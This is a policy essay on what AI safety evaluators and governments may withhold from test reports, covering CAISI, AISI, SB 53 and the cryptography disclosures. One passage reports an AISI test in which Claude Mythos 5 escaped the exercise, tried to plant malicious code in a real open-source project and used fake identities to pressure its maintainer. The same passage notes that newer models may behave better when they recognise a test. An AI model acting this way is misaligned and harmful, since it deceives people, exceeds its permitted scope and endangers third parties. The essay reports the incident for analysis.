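The government has good reasons to keep many details of its tests secret. Published questions could end up in training data. If the government published the score at which a model becomes covered, a developer could aim just below that score. A report on an unpatched weakness would help attackers before it helped anyone else. Even a list of trusted partners could help hackers, since it would identify organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool.

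Confidentiality also matters because participation is voluntary. A month before the executive order, Ball and Frazier (2026) warned in *Kicking the Tires* that the cybersecurity agency CISA would have to protect information about models as carefully as it protects reports of software flaws, or companies might conclude that cooperating leads to leaks.

Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could make companies submit to testing. The most plausible basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry to supply what national defence requires. Biden had used it to require AI testing. But the act mainly concerns things like priority contracts and the production of critical materials. Its power to gather information is meant for purposes such as finding weak points in supply chains, and an order to hand over an unreleased AI model would not fit easily within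 that power.

They thought the president didn't need that power. CAISI could test a model with significant new abilities for two or three weeks before its general release. If it found that the model would expose hospitals, local governments or businesses to attack, it would tell CISA, which might be able to use an existing emergency fund to help them prepare. Companies would have a strong reason to agree, because one that skipped the test and then saw its model used in a wave of cyberattacks would face public fury and probably stricter laws.

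This is a good argument for a modest scheme, but the system that emerged is different. In Ball and Frazier's example, CAISI reaches its conclusion using "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations". The government instead created a classified benchmark, put the NSA in charge of deciding which models were covered and kept the framework secret. Ball and Frazier also didn't discuss export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic five weeks after their article appeared. Once the government has shown that it can take a model off the market, a company may find it hard to treat its requests as optional.

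The reasons for secrecy also apply much better to some parts of the system than to others. Revealing how to fool the test could help someone cheat, but revealing which official makes the decision, how long it may take and whether a company can object could do little harm.

### What Britain publishes

Like CAISI, the British institute AISI depends on companies' cooperation and has no direct regulatory powers, but it has much more money and more than three times the staff. AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan, and on that count AISI's funding is almost six times as large.

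AISI publishes selected findings, including its December figures on evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2. After testing the earlier Mythos Preview, it reported that the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. Ball and Frazier cite this result and note that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Because AISI chooses what to release, readers can't tell from its publications how many worrying results it has withheld.

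AISI's most revealing disclosure was about its own July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, which it ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model left the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Scientific American reports that AISI declared a security incident after its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and that it found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

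AISI announced this in August and called it "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action" (Out-Law). It also described its own mistakes. It had set up the tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. It had also not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction (Cyber Daily).

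AISI said it would add real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests. It had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

In August AISI could not say whether or when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI returned to the question in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, after replaying the scenario. The model attacked just as often when AISI told it the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Yet when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower rate may overstate how much safer they are.

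These findings were uncomfortable for both AISI and Anthropic, which called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". They were also useful to others who run such tests. A laboratory that relied on a model's good character to keep it within bounds would have learned from them that this was unsafe.

AISI had limited choice about disclosure because the model had approached a real person on a public software project, and the story could have come out anyway. AISI also investigated itself, so it had the same conflict of interest as a company reporting on its own incident. But its October account disclosed much more than it needed to contain the embarrassment, and CAISI has published nothing comparable since June.

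### What a public summary could contain

AISI's finding about the 32-step attack shows that a government can publish a meaningful result without revealing the test. Readers learn roughly how hard the task was and how long it would take a person, but not which weaknesses the model exploited. Ball and Frazier do not say how often the model succeeded, which is the main gap in their description.

A summary of a CAISI test could be half a page long. It could include the basics from the STREAM checklist, such as the model version and the number of attempts, along with how many days CAISI had the model. Because a government test can hold up a release, the summary should also state whether the government asked for a change or a delay, which official made that decision, and what the company did.

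An imaginary example might read: "We tested the final model without safeguards for 12 working days. It completed 14 of 40 simulated attacks, compared with 5 for its predecessor. We asked the company to strengthen one safeguard and confirmed in a second test that it had. The company released the model nine days late."

This would let customers judge how thorough the test was and rival companies see whether the government had treated them alike. It would not help anyone carry out an attack or train a model to pass the test. CAISI could publish it on the day of release, or later if the company still had a weakness to fix.

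Some tests would need a vaguer summary. In biology, naming the tasks a model failed could show a weapon-maker which steps officials consider most important. For a test that relied on secret intelligence, CAISI might be able to publish only the general subject, the conclusion and the decision, though even that would be more than the public gets now.

### Bills on government testing

Sexton wants Congress to require testing of any frontier model released in the United States, and to block any model that fails. Evaluations would be "as transparent as practicable", and the government would have to be able to reverse a decision. Sexton suggests giving the job either to CAISI or to licensed private auditors. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but government agencies can be slow, and a president could misuse the power to block a release. Private auditors would be more independent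 of the White House, but the companies would pay them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, an auditor who found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that neither this bill nor the Great American AI Act, a broader draft by the same authors, requires anyone to decide before a release whether the model should go ahead. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before anyone had to make that decision. The Senate proposal to let the government block unsafe models might close that gap.

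The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a permanent basis in law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST, according to Transformer. The House Science Committee took up the bill in late June. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million, but a House rule kept members from adding that much to the smaller bill. Permanent status in law would make it harder for a president to sideline CAISI, but would not by itself require CAISI to publish anything.

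## What may be withheld, and how to say so

Companies, evaluators and governments all have good reasons to keep parts of a safety test secret. But a test report contains a method, some numbers and a conclusion, and a good reason to withhold one of these often doesn't justify withholding the others.

### What each reason can justify

The best reason for secrecy is that some details would help an attacker, such as a working jailbreak or a model's correct instructions for growing a dangerous virus. This can justify withholding methods and transcripts, but rarely a score, because knowing that a model answered 62% of the questions correctly doesn't teach anyone how to grow a virus. But *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that even a general finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new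 threat.

This kind of secrecy can also be temporary. The Forum suggests that a company could share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

An evaluator can withhold nearly all of its test questions, which need to stay out of training data, and still publish the score. SecureBio keeps part of each test entirely to itself and regularly compares models' scores on that part with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them before.

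Trade secrets can justify removing details of how a company trained a model or built its monitoring system. The score of a finished model is harder to call a trade secret, since companies advertise their scores on coding tests. Details of elicitation may be commercially valuable and could help someone misuse the model, but readers need them to interpret a low score. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted companies to publish these details, but there was no consensus. The Forum suggests that a company could at least say how many hours it spent on elicitation.

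Personal data is seldom a serious obstacle, because readers need to know how many people took part in a trial and how much biology they knew, not their names. If a trial involved only three specialists in a narrow field, a company might have to describe them vaguely to keep colleagues from recognising them, but it could still publish their average score.

National security is the hardest reason for outsiders to assess, as the White House showed when it withheld its whole testing framework. It can justify withholding a method based on secret intelligence, and sometimes a number. It may also justify delaying a conclusion while someone fixes a weakness. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, because people will rely on it.

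Embarrassment is not a good reason to withhold information about safety testing. Charnock and colleagues count damage to a company's reputation among the risks of giving evaluators deeper access. Such damage does harm the company, but the public has no reason to protect the company from it. SecureBio's rules do not let developers redact its results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

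A company that wants to withhold something embarrassing often has a better reason to withhold it too. If its weapons filter fails, for example, the details could help attackers. The company can remove those details and still admit that the filter failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed something similar in a risk report. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 search its internal messages, documents and code to check whether the draft report omitted or over-redacted anything. The model took 24 minutes and began by acknowledging its conflict of interest. An AI model can search far more records than a human reviewer could, but this check was not independent, because Anthropic produced both the model and the report.

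### California's redaction clause

California's SB 53 allows a developer to redact the documents it has to publish only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law, which would include privacy laws (*Business and Professions Code*, section 22757.12). Embarrassment is not a listed reason. The list doesn't mention test questions, but a company could probably treat its own as trade secrets.

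The company must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is trying to protect. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

The law doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. Readers would learn very little from "Removed for security reasons." A more useful note might read: "We removed two paragraphs on how our monitor detects attempts to copy the model's weights, because an attacker could use them to avoid detection. The removed paragraphs do not affect our conclusion that the risk is low. Our outside evaluator has read them."

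Some evaluators already write notes like this. SecureBio says whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, and METR did the same in its report on OpenAI's agents. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

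The five-year rule is useful because nobody has to approve a redaction in advance. If the Attorney General later suspects that a company hid a bad score by calling it a trade secret, the unredacted original should still exist.

California's SB 53 requires only summaries of test results, so a company can often leave out a bad result instead of redacting it. Unlike a redaction, an omission doesn't show readers that something is missing. The company also doesn't have to justify the omission or keep the omitted information for five years, as it must with redactions. The main protection is the law's ban on misleading statements, which is difficult to enforce when nobody outside the company knows that the result exists.

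An outside reviewer can help with both problems. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their general scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of another Anthropic report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and the answers to more than two dozen questions. The questions are especially valuable because a reviewer who reads only the unredacted report will miss whatever the company left out of it.

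### Canada's advice to evaluators

While SB 53 lists the reasons a company may redact information, Canada's AI safety institute starts with what an evaluator should include. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the AAIMES Network, an international network of government testing bodies, the institute advises evaluators to "maximize transparency" by default. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose of a test and the situations it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and other limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

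The Canadian guidance gives an example of why uncertainty matters. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Security is a poor reason for a company to leave out the interval, which is no use to an attacker.

The guidance identifies three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous contents, attack methods, and test questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators haven't agreed on how many questions to withhold. Developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially.

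The Canadian list omits trade secrets, which come first in California's, possibly because the Canadian guidance is for evaluators of all kinds, many of whom have no product to protect. The guidance is also only advice, whereas a company can be fined for ignoring California's SB 53.

Evaluators are also expected to provide a substitute for anything they leave out. If a dataset is too dangerous to publish, they should describe how they created and checked it, and perhaps write some harmless examples. This is a good rule for companies too, because it means they have to do some work to keep information secret.

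### A biological test in three tiers

The Canadian institute and the Frontier Model Forum both recommend giving different people different amounts of detail. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help someone fix failed laboratory work on viruses. With its safeguards removed, the model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly, while human specialists average 40. The company could divide the information like this:

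| Recipient | What they receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The purpose, the method in outline, a harmless sample question, the score of 62% (95% confidence interval 52–71%), the specialists' score, and the conclusion that the model has reached the company's threshold | Compare models and ask what safeguards the company has added |
| A vetted evaluator | Transcripts, grading rules and details of elicitation | Check the score and whether the conclusion follows from it |
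| The government | The hazardous details, such as which viruses and laboratory steps the model helped with | Warn laboratories and DNA suppliers, and prepare defences |

Letting the evaluator read the transcripts could change the published result. If the transcripts showed that the model ran out of space in 12 of its 38 wrong answers, its true score might be as high as 74%. Nobody could discover this from the public summary. Charnock and colleagues suggest ordinary precautions for sharing such material, including encrypted file transfers and a log of which files each evaluator opened.

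Who decides what belongs in each tier is a difficult question. Under the Forum's scheme, what belongs in each tier can depend on the test result. If a model crosses a threshold, the researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. If a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts think it should publish more than usual so that others can check the claim.

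A company has good reason to publish more about a test of dangerous capabilities when the model fails it than when the model passes. The details of a failed test are less useful to attackers, and a mistaken claim of safety could lead to a release without proper safeguards. But this also gives the company a respectable excuse to say less about a result it dislikes. To guard against that, the company could decide before the test what it will publish for each possible result. It could also print a statement from an independent body that has seen the sensitive details, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows.

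### Private facts and public verdicts

Readers of such a statement have to trust a judgment without seeing the evidence. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls it "evidence-laundering" when an outsider studies a company's private information and publishes only a conclusion, for example that things look all right. Shlegeris doesn't mean the term as a criticism and plans to replace it because it sounds like one.

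The test under this definition is whether the conclusion depends on facts that the report doesn't state. If an evaluator writes that a company's monitor missed 4 of 50 planted attacks, readers have to trust the figure, but they can decide for themselves whether the monitor is good enough. If the evaluator writes only that the monitor is adequate, readers have to trust that judgment as well.

The hidden facts may also belong to the evaluator, so readers may have to take something on trust even when an evaluation doesn't depend on company secrets. Shlegeris classes dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK's AISI as relying on the evaluator's hidden facts, and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek as relying on neither kind.

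The criticism that the term suggests is serious and much the same as Cotra's objection to evaluators who publish only a verdict. But when the facts really can't be published, a trusted judgment may be much better than nothing. How much better depends largely on whether the evaluator would have objected to a dangerous model.

Suppose you think there is an even chance that a model is safe, and an evaluator approves 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Its approval should raise your confidence that the model is safe to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Another evaluator that approves 90% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones could announce its approval in the same words, but that approval should raise your confidence only to about 53%.

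Readers therefore need to know whether an evaluator has ever given a bad verdict, and what it would lose by giving one. A commenter on the post compared evaluators to someone whose sibling will stop confiding in them if they tell their parents about something serious. Shlegeris agreed that this was concerning but said Redwood was mostly not in this position, because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with AI companies.

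An evaluator also has to decide what to conclude when a company won't show it something. If it assumes the worst, the company has a reason to disclose, but the verdict may be wrong. Shlegeris recalls that the website AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and that some people at Google DeepMind then found the site less credible. If the evaluator makes its best guess instead, a company with an unusually bad secret benefits from hiding it. The evaluator could help by publishing both its best guess and a list of what the company refused to show.

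### The cryptography findings

In December 2026, the public had to rely on the judgment of trusted parties about a discovery with consequences for most of the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said that each company, independently of the other, had discovered while testing unreleased models that some cryptographic methods used to secure the internet are flawed. The problem lies in the mathematics behind these methods. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, don't share it. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

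The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

Withholding the methods is easy to defend, since they could help people attack systems still in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. It is sensible to publish the harmless findings and withhold the dangerous ones.

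The public also learned the practical conclusion, that systems should switch to post-quantum cryptography quickly. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed but could not give all the details. He did name two widely used methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, as the ones to worry about.

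The case for withholding the dates is weaker. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem in private since the summer. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a delay in warning people could do harm. Rivals might learn something from exact dates about how fast the models are improving, but the month of each discovery would probably reveal little and would let outsiders judge whether the warning came promptly.

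Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the kind of judgment Shlegeris describes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the agency's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but that it posed no immediate threat. This is useful because the agency doesn't share AI companies' interest in making their models sound powerful. But the NSA had briefed the agency, so its judgment may not have been independent.

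The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports this kind of caution within limits. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly when people need time to understand and fix the problem. But careful disclosure is different from slowing the research. Cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open inquiry and attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

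Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so may gain from more work on cryptography, but the distinction is sound and relevant to a current dispute. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the AI companies to pause this research, while the NSA has challenged such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If others can make the same discovery, secrecy only delays its spread. In cryptography the delay is clearly useful, because it gives people time to install a replacement that already exists. The companies could reasonably publish their methods once most important systems have switched. A company that withholds a finding about biological weapons may have no such replacement to wait for. It could still set a date in its redaction note for reviewing the decision, so that the secrecy doesn't become permanent by default.
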